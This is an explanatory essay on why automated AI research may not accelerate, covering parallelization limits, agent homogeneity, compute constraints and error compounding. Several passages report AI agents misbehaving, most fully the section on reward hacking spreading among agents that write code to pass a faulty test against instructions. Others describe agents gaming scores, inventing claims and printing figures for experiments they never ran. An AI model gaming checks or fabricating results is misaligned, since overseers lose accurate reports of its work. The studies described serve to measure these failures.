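In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the factory would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build the simulator first.

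Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps researchers split up a problem, work on the parts at the same time and put the results back together, including software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The current state of this technology limits how much research effort a problem can absorb, and raising that limit also takes research.

Whether automated research accelerates then depends partly on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose a company has already reached it and its technology is improving by 10 percent a year. Each doubling of the technology quadruples the research effort available, because the AI researchers become both better and cheaper, but it also makes further improvements twice as hard to find. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

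1. The ceiling also quadruples. All the new effort is useful, and growth rises to 20 percent, just as it would with no ceiling.
2. The ceiling triples. Growth still accelerates, but only to 15 percent.
3. The ceiling doubles. Useful effort only just keeps up with the rising difficulty, so growth stays at 10 percent. Automation may have raised the growth rate at the start, but it doesn't keep raising it.

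The ceiling can only weaken the case for acceleration. Progress still doesn't accelerate in Trammell's model if the returns to research are below 1, and it might not accelerate even if they are above 1.

Trammell nevertheless expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than the ceiling. If so, we can't learn much from historical data about where the ceiling is. The model gives good reason to think the standard estimates leave something out, but nobody has yet measured how much.

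### Steps that have to wait

Part of the limit comes from steps that researchers have to do in order. Training a model is a long series of calculations, each of which depends on the one before. With more chips, a company can train more models side by side, but beyond some point it needs faster chips to finish any one of them sooner.

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture, gives the speedup when workers can share only part of a job:

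speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

Here *s* is the share of the work that has to be done in sequence and *n* is the number of workers. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, including a ten-day training run that can't be split among agents. Ten agents would finish in 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred would take 10.9 days (9.2 times as fast) and a thousand would take 10.1 days (9.9 times as fast), and adding more could never bring the total below the ten days needed for the training run.

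This limit applies to each project separately. With enough computing, the company could split a thousand agents into 100 teams and finish 100 such projects every 19 days. Results would accumulate quickly, but research compounds only when the results of one project feed into the next, so the length of each project still matters.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay published on Interconnects in March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses Amdahl's law to argue against a rapid takeoff. He expects AI to become central to building AI, but with increasing waste as companies add agents and computing, so that progress looks closer to linear than exponential. One source of waste is that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Another is that people will still compete for billions of dollars' worth of computing.

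Lambert worries most about the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem soon.

Lambert also predicted that directing 10,000 agents at one problem would be nearly impossible, but OpenAI did so six months later. According to *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), around 10,000 agents working at the same time produced the final Navier–Stokes proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) estimates that the run took four days and would have cost a customer several million dollars. So Lambert was wrong about what is possible, at least in mathematics, where agents don't have to wait for training runs and a computer can check the answer. Lambert could still be right about diminishing returns, since we don't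 know how much longer 1,000 agents would have taken.

### Copies that think alike

Ten people who choose projects without consulting one another will sometimes choose the same one. If they pick at random from ten equally attractive projects, they will cover 6.5 of them on average. Copies of a single model are likely to overlap more because they share preferences. Suppose each agent has an 80 percent chance of choosing the same favourite, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Ten agents then cover an average of 2.8 projects, and even 100 agents cover about nine. A manager could cover all ten projects with ten agents by assigning each a different one.

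Models sometimes agree about this much. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river.

They were re-examining a well-known result from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The original study collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, so a company can't assume that mixing several models will give it much variety.

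Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, and such answers have very little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20 to 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. A high score therefore partly reflects that two answers address the same question. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. It is unclear how much of that is specific to AI, because neither group measured how similar people's answers would be.

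The overlap seen with metaphors also appears in research. In the tests of research taste, several models started with the same experiment, and Prime Intellect's agents kept arriving at the same winning methods. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compares agents' full written reasoning and finds that the overlap grows as more agents join and shrinks as the agents become more varied.

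A survey, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), suggests that this narrowness may be built into current models, so that adding agents won't fix it. That seems too pessimistic, because Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers by changing the prompt, and Anthropic's alignment agents did much better when each began from a different direction. It's harder to know whether agents told to be different come up with ideas that are both different and good.

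Trammell agrees that the similarity of today's agents is a severe limitation, and gives the example that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain, so Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones. This is plausible, though it depends on developers investing in variety as well as higher scores.

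### Experiments with more agents

Trammell proposes having larger and larger populations of agents work on a research problem, such as the nanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. This would show where the ceiling is, the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Most published experiments are much smaller. Many also hold the total budget fixed, so they test whether splitting a given amount of work among several agents helps.

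*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using the same amount of computing for each. Whether teams helped depended on the task. Teams did up to 81 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. In a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. That threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37 percent of the variation in results.

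None of those tasks was really research. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with four problems on which agents propose a solution, see its score and try to improve it. One used the nanochat training code that Karpathy's agent had edited. On the other three, four separate agents sharing one agent's budget beat the single agent's average by 10 to 21 percent, but on nanochat they gained nothing.

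Much of the benefit seems to have come from avoiding bad runs. On a programming contest problem, the four agents' average was 21 percent higher than the single agent's, but their best run was only 5 percent higher. Tan and colleagues ran each arrangement just three times, so these figures are uncertain.

Every arrangement eventually stalled, including a team whose members could see one another's solutions. As the record of past attempts grew, the agents made smaller and smaller changes. Tan and colleagues then deleted everything except the team's best solution and restarted from there. Over the next 30 attempts per agent, the restarted team improved by 9.2 percent on average, compared with 1.4 percent for a team that carried on. The gain varied a lot between runs. Restarting also helped single agents. Agents apparently benefit from starting with a good result but can be held back when they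 also receive the whole history of how others reached it.

The main advantage of a team may be speed. Zarov and colleagues trained a model to work as an organisation in which a lead agent brings in up to eight specialist agents. On olympiad-level proofs, its score rose from 23.8 percent with one agent to 39.0 percent with the full team. But across 12 benchmarks, a single agent allowed to produce as much text as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the team's gain. The team reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

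Zarov and colleagues also put two other models into the same kind of organisation without the special training. Each did worse on 12 of 16 benchmarks than it had alone. This fits Trammell's view that using many agents well is a technology that someone has to develop. It is encouraging that training can improve how well agents work together, but even the trained organisation gave no benefit on coding tasks.

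Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two leading models on coding, both as single agents and as teams, at two levels of effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in score. *AIRA_2* (2026) presents a formula for how research performance depends on the number of agents and the time they have, with diminishing returns to both. Its designers built diminishing returns into the formula before fitting it, so a good fit is only weak evidence that returns diminish.

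By contrast, *ENPIRE* (2026) reports that adding agents greatly reduced the time needed to teach robots new skills. Each new agent came with its own robot, so a larger team could run more experiments at once. A company that adds agents without adding chips doesn't get that benefit.

Larger teams also need more coordination. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950, so letting every agent talk to every other soon takes a lot of effort. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) recommends restricting which agents communicate with each other.

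Copies of a model do have some advantages over people here. Trammell points out that a new copy can start with the same knowledge as existing copies, and that copies can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can work together.

But sharing finished work is easier than sharing plans. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents working on a software library shared their notes and attempts. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the second version of each feature added nothing to the best score. When they duplicated the first feature, neither could yet see the other's attempt. For the second, one agent had announced its plan in the notes, but the other would have known only if it had reread the right note. The system recorded both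 duplicates as improvements because it compared each with the same agent's previous version.

The obvious remedy is to tell agents what to work on. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), teams that shared results and had specialised roles wrote GPU code that took 1.3 to 33.9 percent less time to run than code from teams that only shared results, across seven comparisons. Better organisation helps teams of this size, but it is much harder to say whether it would keep thousands of agents from interfering with one another.

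### Computing for experiments

Even perfectly coordinated agents would need computing to test their ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, extra labour is useless without extra computing. If it is between zero and 1, extra labour helps, but only up to a limit. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing.

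The table shows what this means for a company that gets 900 times as much research labour but no more computing for experiments. It assumes that the two inputs count equally and that no work overlaps.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace of research, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 | the same |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 2.58 | about 300 times |

The third row is the easiest to check. When the elasticity is 1 and the inputs count equally, the pace is proportional to the square root of each input, and the square root of 900 is 30.

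Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two versions gave 2.58 and −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the two estimates are at opposite ends of the table.

The versions differ because they count different things. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years, and the companies responded by buying much more computing per employee. In the first version, this is evidence that computing can easily replace researchers, and therefore that researchers can easily replace computing.

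The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even though computing got cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, as one would expect if their researchers couldn't do without large experiments.

It isn't obvious which version is right, and Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also had to assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which they admit could make the estimate badly wrong.

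The first version's estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold of 1. With an elasticity below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, progress can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find over time, and in that case it would accelerate with human researchers alone.

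Suppose the elasticity is in between, at exactly 1. Each input then has a fixed weight, which in a competitive market equals its share of spending. Computing probably makes up about two thirds of what a leading AI company spends on research, and staff the rest. If only labour grows, the returns to research, *r*, fall to about a third of their usual value. The estimates of 1.4 for image recognition and 1.6 for reinforcement learning both drop to about 0.5.

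Davidson and Houlden lowered *r* by only a quarter for the same reason. If they had divided it by three and kept their other adjustments, their final figure would have been about 0.5 rather than 1.2, and progress would slow down.

Better algorithms let a company match last year's models with less computing, but they also let it get more out of its largest training runs. As Whitfill and Wu note, the number of experiments it can run at that size therefore stays the same. The company can run more experiments only if it is willing to test new ideas on models no better than last year's.

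### How much can small experiments tell us?

When computing is scarce, researchers can run smaller experiments, but these may miss the most important ideas. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the Transformer's advantage appeared only at large scale. They warn that some algorithms could even make small models worse and large ones better, so a company that tested only small models would discard them.

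The historical examples are more mixed than this suggests. The Transformer had an eightfold advantage over the LSTM even in small models, so a researcher with a modest budget would have noticed it. The Chinchilla correction would have been harder to find, because the old and new rules for balancing model size against data gave similar efficiency at the scales where researchers first tested them.

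Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that growing budgets, more than a steady flow of new ideas, may explain much of the apparent progress in algorithms. If companies kept the same algorithms but trained ever larger models, the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM would keep growing. Researchers would see rapid progress if they used the LSTM as the baseline, but none if they used an ordinary Transformer. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get this kind of progress, because it depends on training larger models.

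For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine having 900 times the labour, in the form of 30 fast copies of every employee. Most named the time and computing needed for experiments as the main bottleneck. The table gives their guesses about the overall pace of progress.

| Researcher | Normal progress | Time it would take instead | Speedup |
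|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Even the most optimistic guess is below the 30-fold speedup that equal weights would give. If labour has a weight of one third instead, 900 times the labour gives a speedup of about 9.7 times, well inside the researchers' range. The fourth researcher expected the first three years of progress to come ten times as fast and later progress to be slower, as would happen if the easy savings ran out. The first and fifth expected the speedup to grow.

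These are guesses by five people whom the interviewers knew professionally, and they date from March 2024, when AI agents could do very little research. The scenario also made the generous assumption that the company's computing would keep growing at its recent rate, with enough extra to run all the copies. In practice, agents and experiments would compete for the same chips.

The researchers disagreed most about how much more they could get out of the available computing. One thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5 percent, while another said tenfold. Their estimates for better-designed experiments ranged from about 10 percent to fivefold, and for eliminating bugs from 5 percent to fivefold. Some of them counted as bugs both coding errors and experiments that answered the wrong question, which a more careful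 researcher would not have run.

One researcher thought that competent people already choose experiments about as well as anyone could. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so choosing better could help a great deal. The second view seems more likely, because the gains from past innovations have been very unequal. But choosing better requires research taste, which is where agents are still weakest. A company could also steer its agents towards work that needs little computing, such as improving prompts and the software around a model.

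Small experiments would be much more useful if researchers could reliably predict full-size results from them. If a test at a thousandth of the size were just as informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu show that such a fixed advantage doesn't change whether progress accelerates, because it raises the pace only once. To change that, the predictions would have to keep getting better, and checking them would still take some large training runs.

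## How errors build up when results rest on earlier results

A large population of automated researchers will produce some wrong results. A wrong result that nobody uses wastes only the effort spent on it. But research compounds because later work uses earlier work, so one mistake can invalidate every later result that depends on it.

### Chains of results

In the simplest case, a conclusion needs every one of *n* earlier results, and each is sound with probability *p*:

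chance that all the results are sound = *p*^*n*

If each result has a 95 percent chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is 36 percent for 20 results and 8 percent for 50. The problem would be easy to overlook, because someone who carefully checked five of the 50 results would have a 77 percent chance of finding nothing wrong.

Small gains in reliability help a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can get before the chance of finishing it without a mistake falls to some level *s*:

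*n* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

When *s* is one half, *n* is about 14 if each step is 95 percent reliable, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. The last improvement, of less than one percentage point, allows a chain ten times as long.

The formula applies only when the conclusion needs every result, errors are independent and nobody repairs them. Real research often meets none of these conditions. A paper may cite 50 others but depend on only five, and several separate lines of evidence may support the same claim.

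Copies of one model probably don't make independent errors. In an extreme case, 50 agents all use the same piece of code, which has a 5 percent chance of containing a bug that ruins every result. Each result is still 95 percent reliable, but the chance that all 50 are sound is also 95 percent, compared with about 8 percent if the errors were independent. If the bug exists, though, all 50 results are wrong, and they may well agree with one another, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

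Some evidence suggests that agents' errors are related in this way. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines 800 research attempts by eight combinations of model and software, and finds the same core failure patterns in all eight, although some combinations invented results much more often than others. This makes it more likely that they make the same mistake on the same task, but doesn't prove it. Reviewing agents can also share the errors of the agents they review. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), they often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they check whether a report is consistent and miss mistakes made earlier.

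Fixing errors matters even more than independence. If researchers later found and fixed four out of every five errors, only 1 percent of results would stay wrong, and the chance that all 50 were sound would rise from 8 to 61 percent. Researchers get many chances to catch errors, because a wrong result tends to cause trouble when someone tries to use it.

Agents don't always take these opportunities. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent trying to identify a molecule. The agent noticed that its proposed structure implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement indicated three, but submitted the structure anyway. Another agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed without looking at the list.

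Other agents have done much better. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), research agents reported that a checking program they had received was broken, and one noticed that two supposedly different test files were identical. In two of the four cases where agents gamed the scoring, they described the trick in their own reports before the human operator found it. So the assumption that nobody repairs errors is too pessimistic, though nobody has measured how often agents do so across a long series of projects.

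### When a model sees its own mistakes

The chain formula also assumes that the error rate is the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that almost any model could do a single step. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. The models then received one word at a time and had to keep a running total of the paired numbers.

Nearly all the models got the first step right. But by the 15th step, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, and models became less accurate as they went on.

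This could have happened because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. With a perfect history, the largest models were still almost perfectly accurate at step 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Larger models were no less vulnerable, perhaps because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain another.

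Models that reason at length before answering stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the history helped other models, but telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

Reasoning also made models far more reliable over long tasks. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, GPT-5 could correctly add up about 2,200 numbers at least 80 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. By the chain formula, that works out to about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and about one in 2,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.

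These models are more than a year old, and nearly all of today's research agents reason before they act, so this effect is probably a minor obstacle now. However, the task measured only whether a model could add the next number correctly when its previous total was wrong, and a researcher who builds on a false result can reach a false conclusion even if every later step is correct.

### Skills that get lost in copying

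Anthropologists have studied a related problem, in which each generation copies the previous one imperfectly. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, tried to explain why Tasmanians had apparently lost valuable technologies. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Bone tools became rarer and cruder, and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, while Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

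In Henrich's model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of these becomes the example for the next generation. The average skill changes in each generation by

change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Here α is the skill that a typical learner loses in copying, β is how widely learners' results vary, and *N* is the number of learners. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the skewed distribution Henrich uses, the Gumbel distribution, in which exceptionally good results are more common than on a bell curve. Skill improves if

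*N* > e^(α/β − 0.577)

About 83 learners are enough if the loss is five times the spread, about 12,400 if it is ten times, and about 1.8 million if it is 15 times. A larger population helps only logarithmically, because each tenfold increase in *N* offsets the same additional loss.

This would explain why the Tasmanians lost complex skills but kept simple ones. A skill with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,700 learners to survive. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, as in one of Henrich's illustrations, they would slowly lose that skill, while a skill with a ratio of 5 would keep improving. Tasmanian stone tools did improve somewhat during the same period.

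Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested Henrich's model with a bell curve and found that its main result still held. In that version, a thousand learners could make up for an average loss of 3.2 standard deviations, but a million would be needed to make up for 4.9.

Vaesen's more serious objection to using the model to predict progress was that it exaggerates how much a larger population would gain, because it assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person. That assumption is cautious when the model is used to explain why a society lost skills, since copying less skilled people would make the losses worse. If everyone copies someone at random, a variant of the model in Henrich's own paper predicts no progress at all. In Vaesen's simulations of a related model, a larger population helped people who copied at random only within a certain range of population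 sizes.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) went further in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, arguing that people in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents and that the archaeological evidence doesn't fit the model's predictions. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the theory requires people to copy the successful only some of the time, and that laboratory experiments support it. They also argued that the relevant population is the number of people who exchange information, which can differ greatly from the size of a local population.

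The reply is right that imperfect selection doesn't rule out progress, but it understates how much larger a population progress can then require. In Henrich's equation for a mixture of learning from a parent and copying the best, the required population stays the same however rarely people copy the best, but only because learning from a parent is assumed to lose no skill on average. If it lost as much as copying the best does, and people copied the best half the time, the required population would be roughly the square of the original figure, or 6,900 learners instead of 83.

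Whatever happened in Tasmania, the model's assumption that copying is imperfect clearly doesn't apply to computer files, so a stored program or proof loses nothing however many agents use it. Agents still lose information when they summarise results, rebuild a method from a written description, or repeat a claim without its qualifications. A company can avoid much of this by having agents pass on code and data as well as papers. That would usually be more effective than adding agents, since subtracting 2.3 from the model's ratio of loss to spread has the same effect as multiplying the population by ten.

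The spread is a bigger concern. In Henrich's model, it helps if learners make different mistakes, because some turn out to be improvements. Copies of one model tend to produce similar outputs. If this halved the spread without changing the typical loss, a loss-to-spread ratio of 5 would become 10, and the required population would rise from 83 to 12,400. Agents also have to identify the best earlier result, which is difficult without a reliable score.

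### Errors passed from agent to agent

An agent that receives a false claim from another agent may repeat it, ignore it or correct it. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team and report that teams of agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams under a lead agent. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work the failures caused, and are only weak evidence of how often the teams gave wrong answers.

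The effect on final results was much smaller. Teams whose agents worked separately failed at 63 percent of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53 percent rate for single agents. Teams with a lead agent failed at 54 percent. The amplification figure also had no statistically significant effect on performance after Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams.

The agents working separately did badly partly because the system joined their answers together without comparing them. In teams that did compare answers, factual errors were 23 percent less common on average than for a single agent. Teams with a lead agent left out relevant facts in about 8 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 25 percent for single agents. The most complicated teams, with both a lead agent and direct communication between members, built up slightly more numerical errors than single agents. So communication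 can spread mistakes, but in these tests it corrected more mistakes than it spread.

The risk is greater when several agents repeat the same claim. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) follows a single false statement through teams of agents. The error spreads one agent at a time when each agent passes its output to the next, but it can spread much faster when agents hear from several others at once, because each repetition is another chance to convince an agent. If each mention had a 20 percent chance of convincing an agent, three mentions would have a 49 percent chance. The agent may also count the three mentions as separate confirmations, even though they all come from one mistake.

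*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors in the final reports of three systems that search for information and write about it. In two of them, 85 and 100 percent of the errors began with the agent that coordinated the others. In the third, nearly half began elsewhere and remained in the final report. In one case, a searching agent invented a claim and two other agents passed it on. In another, agents repeated a statistic word for word, along with a citation that did not support it. A later researcher would have to open the cited source to discover the error.

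### Code that gets harder to extend

A correct result can also slow down the work that builds on it. For example, a quick addition to a program may work today but make later additions harder.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can keep extending their own programs. It used 36 problems, each with three to eight stages. At each stage, an agent received new requirements and its code from the previous stage, but it had no memory of writing that code and couldn't see the tests. One problem began with a tool for searching Python files and later required support for other languages, so an agent that had built everything around Python would have to redo much of its work.

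None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of the stages, and passed all the tests for new requirements at 28.1 percent. So at almost half of those stages, the program still failed a test for an earlier requirement, because GPT-5.5 had either never fixed an early mistake or broken something that used to work.

The code also became messier. Orlanski and colleagues measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Such functions are hard to understand and change. Erosion increased in 77 percent of the agents' attempts. One program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding special cases to it. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end, though some of that increase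 would be normal for a growing program.

Code written by people deteriorates too, but less. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity in overly complex functions | 68% | 34% |
| Redundant or duplicated lines | 44% | 19% |
| Attempts or projects in which erosion increased | 77% | 53% |

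The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Each stage added a substantial feature to a new program, whereas a typical change to an established project may be small. The agents' standard instructions also didn't ask them to keep the code tidy. When Orlanski and colleagues added such instructions, GPT-5.5's erosion score fell from 49 to 21 percent, which is below the human average, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. In most cases the code started out better but still got worse from stage to stage, although GPT-5.4's code improved over the course of the problems.

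This is the reverse of compounding, because earlier results make later ones slower and more expensive. It is probably less serious for research than for software products, because much research code has to work only once. It matters most for tools that every project uses, such as the code for training models. A company could have agents rewrite that code from time to time, but it would need a way to check that the new version still did everything the old one did.

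### Cheating that spreads

Agents spread honest mistakes because they don't notice them, but they may also copy a result they know breaks the rules if it gets a good score. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade them to write code specially to pass a test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

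Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of one another's code, which labelled each program as accepted or rejected by the tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Those two groups might have differed in other ways, since some problems were easier to cheat on. But Vaid also planted a cheat in the record and got similar results. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

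Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, before there was any teammate's cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams did after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

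Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

Agents probably copied the cheats for two reasons. They may have taken a cheat's acceptance as permission, and they often mentioned that acceptance in their written reasoning. The cheats also showed them how to pass a test that no honest program could pass, which would explain why so many agents copied cheats that the record labelled as rejected.

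Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11 percent of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 percent did. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Warnings from honest agents kept the final share down to 12 percent. In smaller teams, though, the timing of a warning mattered. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the record had already marked as accepted.

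Cheating carried over only partly to new problems. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't seen one. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 percent cheated. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. So a company could probably limit the habit by starting new agents often, but the false results would still be in the record.

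All the tasks in these experiments were programming problems with an impossible test, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to ordinary research, but the mechanism is more general. In Henrich's model, learners copy whoever is most skilled. Agents usually have to copy whatever has the best score, so if cheating raises the score, copying spreads cheating as well as good methods. A shared record that would speed up research with good scoring can therefore make research worse when the scoring is poor.

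### Training on a model's own output

Errors can also build up inside the models if a company trains each new generation on text that earlier generations generated. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, which *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) traces to Shumailov and colleagues. Each model's output slightly distorts the data it was trained on, the next model trains on that output and adds further distortion, and after several generations much of the original variety is lost.

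The early results that seemed to seriously threaten self-improving AI mostly described what happens when each generation's output replaces the original data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is then unavoidable in a simple statistical model, where the minimum damage at first grows with the square of the number of generations. Keeping even 1 percent of real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that models degrade less when developers add new output to the real data instead of replacing it. Companies can easily do this, since they have no reason to discard the original data.

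According to *Context Collapse* (2026), other researchers have proved that as little as 0.1 percent AI-generated data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which is only about preventing decline. A model whose errors stay below some limit hasn't collapsed, but it may not be getting better either, and research compounds only if the model keeps improving.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) finds that repeated training on generated examples can make a model better at what it already does well and worse at what it does badly. An automated researcher trained this way could improve at routine experiments and get worse at unusual ones, while its average score hardly changed.

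These results are about output that nobody has checked against anything outside the model. An automated researcher that runs experiments gets new information from them, so training on its results is much less risky, as long as it really ran them. The agents in AgentRxiv sometimes printed realistic figures instead of running the experiments.

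## How checking keeps errors from building up

A modest amount of checking can keep a long chain of results sound. Suppose a share *e* of results is wrong, and a check catches a share *c* of the errors, which someone then fixes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of *n* results are sound is

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*

If each result has a 95 percent chance of being correct, a chain of 50 unchecked results has an 8 percent chance of containing no errors. A check that catches 90 percent of errors reduces the error rate from one result in 20 to one in 200, which raises that chance to 78 percent. At the same risk, a checked chain can be about ten times as long, with 500 results instead of 50.

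Two checks that each catch 90 percent of errors will together catch 99 percent, but only if they miss errors independently of each other. If both miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The designers of early computers had a similar problem, because a long calculation could fail if any one of thousands of vacuum tubes did. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures from 1952, published in 1956), von Neumann showed that unreliable parts can make a reliable machine if their errors are independent enough.

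The simplest method is to run three copies of a machine and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the part that counts the votes fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

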